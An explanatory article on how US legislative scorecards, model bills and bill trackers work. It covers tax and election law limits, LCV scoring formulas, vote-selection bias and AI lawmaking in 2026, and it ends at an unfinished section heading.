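# Legislative scorecards, model bills and bill trackers in AI policy

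## What scorecards, model bills and legislative trackers are

People outside a legislature publish legislative scorecards, model bills and bill trackers to influence or follow its work. A scorecard rates individual legislators, usually with a percentage or letter grade, based on their votes or other acts. A model bill is draft legislation that an outside group writes for legislators in many places to introduce. A bill tracker is a maintained list of bills on one subject, with rules for which bills to include and how to classify them.

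Scorecards, model bills and legislative trackers are all common in the United States, where most of the research on them comes from, and groups that care about artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted them in the past few years. Members of Congress and state legislatures sometimes vote against their own party, so rating each member gives some information beyond party membership. In a parliament where members nearly always follow the party line, the ratings would mostly show which party each member belongs to.

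### An example of each, and who makes them

The John Birch Society's *Congressional Scorecard* is a simple scorecard. The Society, a right-wing membership group that wants a much smaller federal government, picked six House votes from the first half of 2022, on issues including federal spending, aid to Ukraine and gun control. For each it named a "good vote", which was No all six times. A member's score is the percentage of the six on which they cast the good vote. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, got 100 percent and Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker, got 0. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, from the left of the Democratic Party, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a moderate Republican, each cast one good vote and got 17 percent.

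The best-known source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and companies. Its Right to Work Act would forbid employers to make union membership or dues a condition of a job. A legislator in any state can adjust the text to local law and introduce it. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves legislators and staff of both parties, publishes trackers that list state AI bills with the status and a short summary of each. A position tracker is a similar public list, kept up to date, of where each legislator stands on one bill or question. News outlets often run one before a close vote.

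Membership groups and business associations make most scorecards. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, once tried to collect every scorecard of state legislators. *Economic, social issues top concerns in state legislative scorecards* (Faber, 2015) reports that it found 189 scorecards from 103 organisations, covering every state but Alabama. Of those organisations, 85 were nonprofits, 14 were political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, and only one was a newspaper. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, and its affiliates accounted for 19 scorecards, chambers of commerce for 14 and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, for six. Texas had 17 scorecards, while Illinois, with nearly 13 million people, had one.

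These counts are more than ten years old, and Ballotpedia found the scorecards mainly through search engines, so it probably missed groups that only mail ratings to members. It sorted the producers into 54 conservative, 38 liberal and 11 neutral groups. Where a group did not state its leaning and no third party had described it, the researchers could classify it by which party's members scored well. The split is therefore not independent evidence that scorecards favour one party.

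Advocacy groups, trade associations and company lawyers write model bills, as does a state-appointed commission of lawyers that drafts uniform laws on commerce and property. Law firms publish many trackers, because a free list of new rules attracts clients who must comply with them. Individuals make trackers too. One person with a spreadsheet can start one in a weekend, but keeping it correct through fifty legislative sessions is harder.

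### The path of a bill

A bill is a proposal for a law, and only a member of the legislature can introduce one. Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and every state except Nebraska has two as well. A model bill is mostly used before introduction, when its writers look for a member willing to sponsor it. Once introduced, a bill gets a number, and trackers can follow it. Other members can formally support the bill by signing on as cosponsors, which takes little effort and needs no vote, and some scorecards count this.

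The bill then goes to a committee, a small group of members who specialise in the subject. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a markup, where the committee amends the text and votes on sending it forward. A tracker is most useful to campaigners at this stage, because a hearing may be announced only a few days ahead and they need to know when to testify or write.

If the committee approves the bill, the majority party's leaders usually decide whether the whole chamber takes it up. Members can pass a bill by voice vote, calling out "aye" or "no" without a record of who voted which way, or by unanimous consent, when no one objects. They can also hold a roll-call vote, which records each member's choice. In Congress, one-fifth of the members present can demand one. Scorecards rely mostly on roll calls, and a group that wants to affect the outcome sends out a key vote alert beforehand,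 announcing that the vote will count on its scorecard. The second chamber must then pass the same text, and the president or the governor signs or vetoes it.

Most bills never reach a roll-call vote. Members introduce more than ten thousand in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred become law. Floor time is short, and leaders have little reason to use it on a bill that would split their own party or fail. In the Senate, most contested bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Many sponsors know this and introduce a bill mainly to stake out a position. Other proposals survive as part of a huge spending or defence bill, and a vote on the whole package reveals little about what a member thinks of one part. When a Congress ends, every unfinished bill dies, and its sponsor must reintroduce it to try again.

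A scorecard based on floor votes would have missed the work of John Thune, the Republican who leads the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on an AI bill and its successor. The first bill got through committee in the Congress that ended in January 2025 but never became law. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the two were working on the successor in September 2026, though Thune was unsure it would get "any traction".

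Many state constitutions require a recorded vote on final passage, so groups that score state legislatures often have more votes to choose from than groups that score Congress.

### Three routes to influence

Publishing a scorecard, model bill or tracker changes a law only if someone acts differently because of it. These tools could work by influencing voters, by making legislators fear or hope for what a group will do, or by saving labour.

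Scorecards and position trackers may inform voters. Few people follow roll calls, so a grade from a group they know could tell them whether their representative votes as they would like. A researcher could test this by giving ratings to a random half of a sample of voters and comparing how the two halves judge their representatives. Even if the ratings changed voters' judgments, the experiment would not show whether voters come across ratings outside it or read them correctly.

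Legislators might also respond to a scorecard that voters never see, because they expect a good score to bring donations and endorsements, or a bad one to bring an opponent in the next party primary. An issue advocate quoted by Faber called "My organization is scoring this vote" the most powerful words to use on an elected official. The quote reflects what lobbyists believe. To show that the threat works, a study would have to find that members voted differently than they would have without it, for instance by comparing similar votes with and without a key vote alert. Even this comparison can mislead, since groups tend to send alerts on votes they expect to be close.

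Model bills, and to a lesser extent trackers, can influence legislation by saving legislators work. Many state legislators work part-time with little or no staff, and outside groups supply the research, drafting and advice they lack. Political scientists call this help private policy capacity. If model bills work this way, copied text should appear most often in the bills of legislators with the least help of their own. Computers can find passages shared by two bills, known as text reuse, fairly easily, but it is harder to show that a state would not have passed much the same law anyway in its own words.

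A high score is not evidence of a group's influence, though it is often treated that way. The group calculates the score from the member's votes, so a high score shows only that the member voted the way the group wanted. Chip Roy has a 100 percent score from the Birch Society, but a conservative Texas Republican would be expected to vote the same way if the Society did not exist. Party, personal conviction and the views of the district all affect which groups a member agrees with, and groups choose which votes to count with their allies in mind. Measuring influence would require knowing how many votes a scorecard changed, which no scorecard reports.

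### What each kind of group may publish

Two federal agencies set the legal limits on scorecards. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides whether a group keeps its tax exemption, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) decides whether a publication counts as campaign spending. A scorecard can comply with one agency's rules and break the other's.

A charity, or 501(c)(3) organisation after the section of the tax code, has the least freedom, because its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It may not intervene in any campaign for public office. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 78-248* (1978), a ruling that is still in force, the agency worked through four cases:

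- A charity may publish the voting records of all members of Congress on a wide range of subjects, without comment.
- It may put a broad, neutral questionnaire to all the candidates for an office and print the answers.
- It may not do the same with questions that show bias on certain issues.
- A land-conservation charity may not spread a guide to votes on conservation alone widely among voters during a campaign, even if the guide is factual and endorses nobody.

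Taken alone, the fourth case would make almost any single-issue scorecard risky for a charity. But in *Rev. Rul. 80-282* (1980), the IRS allowed a charity to print each member's votes in its newsletter beside its own position and mark who had agreed with it, although the IRS conceded that this format was not neutral. The charity planned to cover every incumbent without identifying those up for re-election, and to warn readers that a few votes are a poor basis for judging a member. It would normally publish after Congress had adjourned, without timing publication to elections. The newsletter went to only a few thousand regular readers nationwide.

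That last condition is hard to reconcile with online publication. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007) treats a web page like printed matter, but none of its 21 examples concerns an online scorecard that marks legislators right or wrong. A charity that posts one on the open web shortly before an election takes a risk that is hard to estimate, because the IRS weighs all the facts of each case.

Key vote alerts are legally safer. In one of the 2007 examples, a university buys newspaper advertisements just before a primary, urging readers to tell a named senator to vote for an education bill. The IRS accepted the advertisements because a vote on the bill was about to take place, they did not mention the election, and education had not divided the candidates. It rejected a similar radio appeal about a governor when no vote was pending and the governor's opponent was campaigning on the issue.

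Offering a model bill to legislators falls under a separate limit on lobbying. A charity is lobbying when it contacts legislators to propose a law or urges the public to do so, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). Charities that choose a numerical test can spend up to 20 percent of their first $500,000 on lobbying and a falling share after that, up to $1 million a year, before a tax applies. Publishing nonpartisan research generally does not count as lobbying, which probably covers a tracker that only lists and describes bills. The penalties for campaign intervention are harsher, and the charity may lose its exemption, pay a tax of 10 percent of what it spent, or both.

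Social-welfare organisations, known as 501(c)(4)s, generally cannot offer donors a tax deduction, but they have much more freedom than charities. The IRS lets them lobby as their main activity and take some part in campaigns, so long as campaigning is not their primary activity. They can therefore publish pointed scorecards and endorse candidates, but rating candidates cannot be their main activity. In *Rev. Rul. 67-368* (1967), the IRS refused the exemption to a group that mainly rated local candidates as average, good or excellent, because it considered comparative rating to be campaign intervention even when nonpartisan. The exact limit on campaigning is unsettled, and Chung notes that a federal appeals court adopted a possibly stricter test in 2024. Many advocacy networks run both a charity and a social-welfare organisation and publish their more pointed material through the second.

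A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may grade candidates however it likes and tell people whom to vote for. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, it may not give money to federal candidates or parties, and it must report its donors to the FEC. It also cannot coordinate its spending with the candidates it helps.

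The FEC's rule on scorecards, set out in *Distributing voting records to the general public*, lets any corporation or union publish the voting records of members of Congress without treating the cost as campaign spending, as long as the material does not expressly urge a vote for or against anyone and no candidate or party was involved in it. The Birch Society cites this rule on its scorecard. Voter guides, which compare candidates, can qualify in two ways under the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal rules. One requires only independence from the candidates and no express call to vote for or against them. The other also requires equal treatment of the candidates and forbids scoring their answers in a way that conveys an election message.

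The FEC judges whether a message expressly calls for a vote by how a reasonable reader would understand it, regardless of the author's intent. Even symbols can count. According to the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, a Sierra Club guide to the 2004 elections used check marks to compare candidates' environmental records, and the FEC concluded that the marks promoted the Democrats John Kerry and Betty Castor. At that time corporations, including incorporated nonprofits like the Sierra Club, generally could not pay for such messages to the public. The Supreme Court ended that ban in 2010 in *Citizens United v. FEC*, so most groups that expressly call for a vote now have to report the spending and include a notice of who paid. For charities, the main constraint is tax law.

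Those rules are being challenged in court. In spring 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a settlement in which the IRS would have stopped enforcing the campaign ban against churches, The Christian Post reported in *Judge rejects IRS agreement to let pastors endorse political candidates* (2026). By September the Justice Department was largely siding with the religious groups on appeal, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). Because the case is about churches, a secular charity planning a scorecard could not safely rely on it.

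### AI lawmaking in late 2026

State legislatures have passed most of the AI legislation in the United States, while Congress has passed very little. State legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills every year, and California and New York have enacted laws regulating the developers of the most capable models.

In mid-September 2026, Roll Call reported that Congress had several bipartisan AI safety bills but that none was close to a floor vote. The broadest, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would block state laws on AI development for three years. This preemption of state law put off some AI safety advocates. Another bill would have the Energy Department test advanced systems, and a third would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. President Trump opposed restrictions on AI companies, and House Speaker Mike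 Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a weak one on consumers' electricity bills.

The few recorded votes on AI in Congress do little to distinguish members. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That spring the House had passed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes, by 409 to 2, and the Senate had approved it by unanimous consent, which doesn't record individual votes. Groups grading members on AI therefore have to rely mostly on cosponsorships and public statements, which carry far less political risk than a contested vote.

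## How a scorecard is built, and what its score measures

The Birch Society's scorecard uses six votes and simple division, and most scorecards start from the same idea. A group first has to choose the votes, decide which side of each was right, and decide how to score absences. It may also count some votes twice or add cosponsorships and letters, and many groups convert the total into a letter grade. Any of these choices can change a member's score a lot, even if the member's behaviour stays the same.

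The League of Conservation Voters (LCV) and its affiliates produced the most scorecards in Ballotpedia's count. LCV explains its scoring rules in some detail, and it has scored Congress for more than fifty years, long enough to see how those rules affect the scores.

### Choosing the votes and the right side

Leaders of the environmental movement founded LCV in 1970, after the first Earth Day, and it has published its scorecard since then, according to LCV's *About the Scorecard*. About two dozen people from environmental and allied organisations propose the votes to score, and a committee of LCV's board approves the list. The panel named in LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard 2025*, the latest edition, includes staff of the Sierra Club and the National Audubon Society, as well as staff of the Center for American Progress and People for the American Way, which work on a much wider liberal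 agenda.

According to LCV, the panel's criteria include a vote's national importance, its margin, the range of issues covered and the implications for racial and environmental justice. LCV normally leaves out issues that had no recorded vote and measures that nearly everyone supports, because such measures don't distinguish members from one another.

The 2025 edition scored 34 Senate votes and 32 House votes, a record. Of the Senate votes, 13 were on resolutions to overturn regulations or land protections and seven were on nominees, according to LCV (2026). One House vote was on the SAVE Act, which LCV opposed because it would make registering to vote harder. A representative who wants strict limits on air pollution but supports that bill loses points. So an LCV score measures agreement with LCV across all the parts of its agenda that reached the floor that year. LCV calls the scorecard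 objective and factual, which is fair for the recorded votes, but choosing which votes to score takes judgment.

Groups also differ in when they choose which votes to score. The Club for Growth's *Congressional Economic Scorecards* use votes on which the Club, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, sent key vote alerts beforehand. LCV keeps a running list of votes it might score but doesn't calculate scores until the session ends. A group that settles its list late already knows how everyone voted, so it could pick votes that make its allies look good. Sending alerts beforehand limits that freedom because the group has to name the votes before it knows the results.

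It is usually easy to decide which side of a vote was right, since a group knows whether it wants a bill to pass. But members sometimes vote No for reasons unrelated to the issue being scored. In April 2017 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, voted against ending debate on Neil Gorsuch's nomination to the Supreme Court, although he wanted Gorsuch confirmed. He did so because the motion was failing and only a senator on the winning side could bring it back for another vote. *Pick Your Poison* (Kisaalita, 2020), a dissertation at the University of Georgia, describes the manoeuvre. A scorecard based only on the recorded vote would have counted McConnell among Gorsuch's opponents.

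### Turning votes into a percentage

LCV's formula is:

score = 100 × pro-environment votes cast ÷ (votes scored − excused absences − votes the member was not eligible to cast)

LCV occasionally counts a vote twice, as it did in 2022 for the Inflation Reduction Act, which funded clean energy, and in 2025 for the Republican budget law that cut much of that funding. With the double vote included, each Senate vote in 2025 was worth just under three points, so two votes, or two unexcused absences, separate a senator with 94 from one with 100.

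LCV calculates a lifetime score by pooling every vote a member has cast instead of averaging the annual scores. Suppose a senator sides with LCV on none of eight votes in one year and on 17 of 34 the next. The pooled score is 17 out of 42, or 40 percent, while the average of the two annual scores is 25 percent. Pooling gives every vote the same weight, so years with more scored votes have a larger effect on the lifetime score.

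Annual scores can jump when the set of votes changes. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator from Maine, scored 31 on the League of Conservation Voters' 2025 scorecard, the highest of any Republican senator, after scoring 0 the year before. *League of Conservation Voters Releases National Environmental Scorecard for Maine's Delegation* (Maine Conservation Voters, 2025) shows that the 2024 edition had only eight Senate votes, half of them on confirmations. The different votes are the simpler explanation for her higher score, though she may also have become greener. *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers* (Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder, 1999) explains that the scale can shift and stretch because groups score different votes each year and in each chamber. The paper provides a statistical correction, but few people who read the scores in a press release will apply it.

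Before 1987, LCV calculated a member's score only from the votes they cast, then took off one to three points for each unexcused absence. Since then it has counted a missed vote the same as an anti-environment vote. Starting with the 2019 edition, it has excused absences for family or medical leave or a disaster in the member's district and left those votes out of the total.

A member with ten scored votes who sided with LCV on six, opposed it on two and missed two would score 75 if LCV excused both absences and 60 if it excused neither. Under the old rule for unexcused absences, the score would have been between 69 and 73. Maine Conservation Voters, which scores the state legislature, lets the legislature's own officers decide what counts as an excuse.

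In 2007 John McCain, then running for president, missed all 15 votes that LCV scored and received a 0. The liberal group MoveOn cited the score in an email attacking his environmental record. *Absences wrecked his rating*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Holan, 2008), rated the charge half true because the number was correct but McCain had averaged 44.3 from 2001 to 2006. Of the eight senators with a zero that year, only McCain had missed every vote. David Jenkins, who had served on LCV's advisory committee and whose Republican environmental group had endorsed McCain, agreed that senators should turn up to vote but thought it disingenuous to treat the absences as evidence of McCain's views.

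The argument for LCV's rule is that ignoring absences would let members skip difficult votes without lowering their scores. But the resulting score combines attendance and agreement, and a reader can't tell from the percentage alone which of them lowered it.

### Adding cosponsorships, letters and statements

In years when an important issue gets no vote, LCV sometimes scores members on whether they cosponsored a bill. In a few cases it has scored them on signing a letter or a discharge petition, which forces a bill onto the House floor if 218 members sign. Other groups score such acts every year, so their scores measure members' effort as well as their agreement with the group.

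The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP) campaigns for strong patent and copyright protection. *The Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2026), which it produces, combines roll-call votes, bill sponsorship and public statements from four Congresses, giving the two most recent more weight. Staff also have to judge whether each bill would help or harm intellectual property. They rated 21 of 35 patent bills as likely to be harmful and 17 of 24 copyright bills as likely to be helpful.

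C4IP gave a C or lower to 342 of the 531 members it graded, which it presents as a sign that Congress is failing to engage with the subject. Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, both got an A+ with numerical scores several times higher than anyone else's. Members who sit on the committees that handle patents have more chances to sponsor bills and speak about them, so the grade probably partly measures committee assignments. A reader can't tell from a C whether a member opposes C4IP's agenda on some bills or has never thought much about patents.

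This method also needs more data than counting votes, and more can go wrong. C4IP published a correction a month after release because a processing error had left out six bills. Adding them changed two members' grades.

The *Palestine Congressional Scorecard* (2026) from AJP Action, a pro-Palestinian advocacy group, adds up points instead of calculating a percentage. It draws on 17 pieces of legislation and 18 letters. Cosponsoring a measure is worth 3 points, a floor vote 2 and a signature on a public letter 1. The points are positive if the act supports the group's position and negative if it opposes it, and missed votes score 0. Under these rules, the member from the earlier example, who voted with the group six times and against it twice, would score 12 − 4 = 8 points, whatever the reason for the two absences.

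AJP Action gives cosponsorship the most points because it considers cosponsoring a bill the strongest action a member can take. That is debatable, since a cosponsor may never have to vote on the bill. But cosponsoring takes some initiative, while floor votes happen whether or not a member wants them.

The group then converts points into letter grades, with different cut-offs for each chamber and for new members, who could not act on measures from before they arrived. A House member who served in both Congresses covered can score from −29 to 35, and −2 to 11 is a C. For a House member who arrived in 2025, the range is −6 to 19, and 0 to 3 is a D. So a House member who took no position on anything would get a C if they served in both Congresses and a D if they arrived in 2025.

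AJP Action's 2024 edition used a weighted percentage, included public statements and graded only Democrats. The group reports that the number of House members with an A rose from four to 30 between the two editions, and it attributes the rise to a change in Congress. Some of the rise may well reflect such a change, since members signed letters and sponsored measures in 2025 that did not exist before. But the two counts are not comparable, because the later edition used a new formula, new cut-offs and a longer list of items.

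Grades that rest mainly on what politicians have said, as some AI safety groups' grades do, take this further from the voting record.

### The gap between the parties

LCV's scores now separate the parties almost completely, but did not at first. In 1970 the average Democratic senator scored 44 and the average Republican 29, according to IFLScience's *Republican Senators Vote Against the Environment and Public Health*. Ten years later Newt Gingrich, the future Republican Speaker, scored 50 and Al Gore, the future Democratic vice president and climate campaigner, scored 35, according to Dykstra's *Keeping score on the environment*. Dykstra's *Meet the Zeroes* gives the figures for 1990. By 2016 the gap between the parties in the House was 89 points, according to SEJ's *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*. The following year 46 Republican senators scored 0,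 according to Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*.

| Year | Chamber | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Senate | 44 | 29 | IFLScience |
| 1980 | House | 54 | 37 | Dykstra |
| 1990 | House | 68 | 40 | Dykstra |
| 1990 | Senate | 65 | 32 | Dykstra |
| 2000 | House | 77 | 17 | Dykstra |
| 2016 | House | 94 | 5 | SEJ |
| 2016 | Senate | 96 | 14 | SEJ |
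| 2017 | Senate | 93 | 1 | Eos |
| 2019 | House | 95 | 13 | Dykstra |
| 2025 | Senate | about 96 | about 3 | Calculated from the state averages in LCV |

The 2025 row counts the two independents who sit with the Democrats as Democrats. LCV's 2025 averages for House committee leaders, 98 for the senior Democrats and 1 for the Republican chairs, give an idea of the gap between the parties. In the 2025 edition, 118 House members and 11 senators, all Democrats, scored 100.

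Geography can't explain most of the gap between the parties, although Republicans now hold more of the farming and mining districts. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) compared senators from different parties who represent the same state and so answer to the same voters. Over five decades, the gap within those pairs was about as large as the gap in the whole Senate.

Lueck, Ramos Pastrana and Torrens (2024), in *The rise of environmental polarization in Congress*, used very close elections to estimate how the winner's party affects the LCV score. Luck largely decides which party wins an almost tied race, so places that narrowly elect a Republican should resemble places that narrowly elect a Democrat. The study found that electing the Republican lowered the score by 39.1 points in the House and 49.7 in the Senate, so party matters a great deal even when voters are similar.

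Neither study separates a change in members from a change in the votes that LCV scores. If LCV now scores more votes on which the parties split cleanly, the scores of same-state pairs and of the winners of close races would also diverge, because LCV scores all of them on the same votes. LCV doesn't fully control which votes it can score, since the majority party's leaders decide what reaches the floor. *Gap widens between Dems, GOP in new green scorecard* (Cama, 2024) reports that after Republicans took over the House in 2023, about 30 more House Republicans scored 0 than the year before, and 40 more House Democrats scored 100. Most of them had been in the House in both years, so the new agenda probably explains a large part of the jump. The new majority can't fully explain it, though, because scores also spread out in the Senate, which stayed Democratic.

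### How the choice of votes creates extremes

James Snyder made this point more generally in *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992). In *Single-Dimension Senatorial Scorecards* (2015), Smith and Yanez Ruiz count it among the studies arguing that group ratings make Congress look more polarised than it is.

In a simple model, nine legislators stand at positions 1 to 9 on a line, and the group that scores them agrees most with number 9. Each vote divides the line at some point, and everyone above that point votes the group's way. The political science site Voteview sets out the same geometry for six legislators and five votes in *Geometry of Perfect One Dimensional Voting*. With nine legislators, eight such votes are possible, one for each gap between neighbours, and the group can score all or only some of them.

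| Legislator | All eight votes | Only the votes splitting 4 from 5 and 5 from 6 | Only the votes splitting 7 from 8 and 8 from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 62.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 17 |

If the scorecard counts all eight votes, scores rise evenly from 0 to 100. If it counts only the two votes near the middle, four legislators get 0, one gets 50 and four get 100. The legislators' positions are the same in both cases, but the second scorecard makes the chamber look like two opposing blocs with a single moderate. Legislators 4 and 6, who are two steps apart, appear as far apart as 1 and 9.

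A score of this kind is the share of the scored dividing lines that a member stands above, so it depends on where those lines are. Close votes have their dividing lines near the middle of the chamber, and groups like to score them because they matter most and because each member's choice looks decisive. Real members are less consistent than these nine, so their scores fit the pattern slightly less well.

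The right-hand column shows a group that scores only votes on which its closest allies disagreed. Smith and Yanez Ruiz cite a 1999 study by Brunell and others that found a similar pattern, with interest groups bunching their opponents near the bottom and making finer distinctions among their allies. LCV's 2025 list includes a vote of this type, on confirming Doug Burgum as interior secretary. The Senate confirmed him by 80 to 17, so at least 27 senators from the Democratic side took what LCV considered the wrong position.

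Keith Krehbiel, another scholar of Congress, examined Snyder's model in *Deference, Extremism, and Interest Group Ratings* (1994) and considered the bias too small to cause wrong conclusions in most research. He argued partly that groups want to tell members apart to know whom to lobby, and that extreme bills rarely reach the floor. The point about lobbying has some force, since a scorecard full of 0s and 100s doesn't help a lobbyist choose whom to approach. The point about extreme bills seems to me less relevant to Snyder's worry, because in the nine-member chamber the moderate bills produce the artificially extreme scores.

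Smith and Yanez Ruiz tested the question on senators from 2007 to 2012. They compared the scores of nine interest groups, including LCV, with two broader measures: the ratings of *National Journal*, a nonpartisan magazine about Washington, and DW-NOMINATE, a scale that political scientists calculate from nearly all recorded votes. The groups cover subjects from taxes to religion, yet almost all the correlations were above 0.8 (ignoring the sign, which only reflects the direction of the scales). A single factor, essentially party, accounted for nearly all the variation. LCV's correlation with DW-NOMINATE was 0.92, up from 0.65 around 1980. They concluded that the Senate itself had polarised and that the groups were mostly reporting it.

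I think that conclusion is half right. The rise from 0.65 to 0.92 is good evidence that members' votes on the environment now line up with their votes on everything else. But a high correlation can't show that scores have the right spread. In the nine-member chamber, the scores from the two middle votes have a correlation of 0.91 with the legislators' true positions, even though every member of a bloc gets the same score. The shape of the distribution is a better test, and Smith and Yanez Ruiz did find more moderates in *National Journal*'s ratings than in the interest groups'.

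Kisaalita's dissertation shows how the choice of votes can hide differences between senators. Four Senate votes in April 2017 led to Gorsuch's confirmation. Three Democrats from Republican-leaning states, Joe Manchin, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly, sided with the Republicans on three of them. On the fourth, which lowered the number of votes needed to end debate on a Supreme Court nominee, every senator voted with their party. The American Conservative Union (ACU), which rates members on how conservative they are, scored only the fourth vote.

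The ACU gave Heitkamp and Donnelly 0 and Manchin 8 in its ratings for the year, and placed all three in a category it called the "Coalition of the Radical Left". Collins was the lowest-scoring Republican with 48, and no senator scored in the 40 points between her and Manchin. On DW-NOMINATE, which runs from −1 to 1, Collins and Manchin were 0.053 apart, under 3 percent of the scale, and Heitkamp and Donnelly were the most conservative Democrats after Manchin.

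Gorsuch's confirmation was only one of the votes the ACU scored that year. Kisaalita also looked at more than thirty years of ratings from the ACU, its liberal counterpart Americans for Democratic Action, and the National Education Association, a teachers' union. She concluded that the votes a group selects reflect its own political motivations. She also found that a small set of votes need not distort the picture, although certain kinds of votes can change it substantially. How a group chooses its votes therefore matters more than how many it scores.

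### Missed votes and the "most liberal senator"

A rating can be wrong even when there is no agenda behind it. In February 2004 *National Journal* ranked John Kerry, then close to winning the Democratic nomination for president, as the most liberal senator of 2003, based on 62 votes chosen by its reporters and editors. Kerry scored 96.5 and his rival John Edwards scored 94.5, according to Government Executive's *Kerry rated most liberal member of Senate* (2004). When a reporter asked Kerry about the ranking at a debate, he called it a laughable characterisation.

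Kerry missed 37 of the 62 votes while campaigning. The magazine left out those votes, and it also left out social issues and foreign policy, where he had cast too few votes to be rated. According to *How Liberal is John Kerry?*, an article by FactCheck.org, that left 19 votes on economic policy, and he took the liberal side on all of them. Missing votes therefore helped put Kerry at the top of *National Journal*'s list, whereas under LCV's rule it had sent McCain to the bottom.

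Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Most Liberal Senator*, examined how much confidence the ranking justified. They treated votes like answers in an opinion poll. Each vote gives some information about where a senator stands, and fewer votes mean a larger margin of error. Their model assumes that a senator has a preferred position on a line from liberal to conservative and tends to vote for whichever option is nearer to it. The model uses the votes to estimate each senator's position and how uncertain that estimate is.

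Kerry's margin of error was large because he missed 60 percent of votes, against a Senate average of 2.9 percent, and voted almost entirely one way on the rest. Clinton and colleagues compare this second problem to a student who gets every question right. The teacher knows the student is good, but needs harder questions to find out how good. The same applies to any member who scores 0 or 100 on a scorecard.

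The working paper gives the probability that Kerry was the most liberal senator as 0.30 in the abstract and conclusion but 0.38 in the detailed results, without explaining the difference. Either way, the most liberal senator was probably someone else. Paul Sarbanes and Jack Reed were close behind at 0.28 and 0.24, and the data were also consistent with Kerry being only the 20th most liberal.

They then repeated the analysis with the 498 non-unanimous votes of the previous Congress, of which Kerry had missed only 15. He ranked as the 16th most liberal senator, with a range from 10th to 20th, and the chance that he was first was practically zero. Kerry was clearly liberal by either measure, but the second analysis placed him only among the most liberal fifth of the Senate.

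Absences also change the mix of votes a candidate casts. Candidates return to Washington for the votes their party needs most, as Kerry did in May 2003 to oppose a large tax cut, and party loyalty has the most influence on these votes. More such votes would not fix the estimate. Clinton and colleagues thought it might be unrealistic to judge a candidate's ideology from votes cast during a presidential campaign.

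Their correction came out in the election year but made little difference to how people used the ranking. In October the Republican National Committee ran an advertisement calling Kerry "the most liberal man in the Senate". He was 11th in *National Journal*'s own career ratings. Four years later the magazine ranked Barack Obama the most liberal senator for 2007, and the committee issued a fact sheet about it within hours, PolitiFact reported.

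### What scores reveal about the groups

Because of problems like these, many political scientists stopped using interest-group ratings to measure legislators' views. *In defense of the lowly scorecard* (Chand, Schreckhise and Parry, 2014) argues that the ratings are still useful for studying the groups themselves. For example, a group that gives most senators high marks is presumably satisfied with the Senate.

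Researchers collected 105,893 ratings of senators by 249 organisations from 1999 to 2010. Some groups, mostly charities afraid of losing their tax exemption, list votes and mark agreement without calculating a score, so the researchers calculated one. They left out ratings of candidates who had no record in office. For some of the analysis they also dropped groups that used fewer than three votes or other criteria, because a one-vote scorecard can only produce 0s and 100s.

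Business and professional associations were fairly satisfied in every Congress except the one that began in 2009, when Democrats had a large majority. Unions gave higher marks when Democrats controlled the Senate. Public interest groups, which seek benefits for people beyond their own members, were the least satisfied whichever party was in charge. A group's satisfaction was unrelated to its membership size, its money, or its spending on campaigns and lobbying.

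The last finding, if it holds, would surprise the many people who expect big spenders to be happier with Congress. In *Interest Group Scorecards and Legislative Satisfaction*, the dissertation behind the article, Chand (2013) frames the question as whether public policy favours private interests over public ones. The pattern for business and public interest groups fits the view that it does, but the result on money does not fit the simplest version of that view, in which groups buy what they want.

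Using the ratings to measure a group's satisfaction with legislators doesn't remove the selection problem. In the nine-member chamber, the average score falls from 50 to 17 when the group switches from scoring all eight votes to scoring only the two at its own end of the line. By Chand and colleagues' measure, the group would have become much less satisfied, although no legislator had changed position. Public interest groups may give Congress low scores partly because they choose votes they expect to lose, which rally members and donors, while a trade association may prefer to score bills that are going to pass.

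The article's partial answer is that a group's harsh marks express its real view, including its view of which votes matter, just as pollsters accept Democrats' disapproval of a Democratic official as a real opinion. That seems right to me, but the average score then measures how a group chooses to present Congress, which can differ from how much the group gets out of Congress.

A scorecard's list of votes is easier to interpret than its scores. The article cites a 2008 study by McKay that used scorecards only to identify which votes each group cared about. For example, the 2025 scorecard from LCV, an environmental group, lists a voter-registration bill alongside 13 attempts to overturn environmental rules.

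## Whether scorecards change how legislators act

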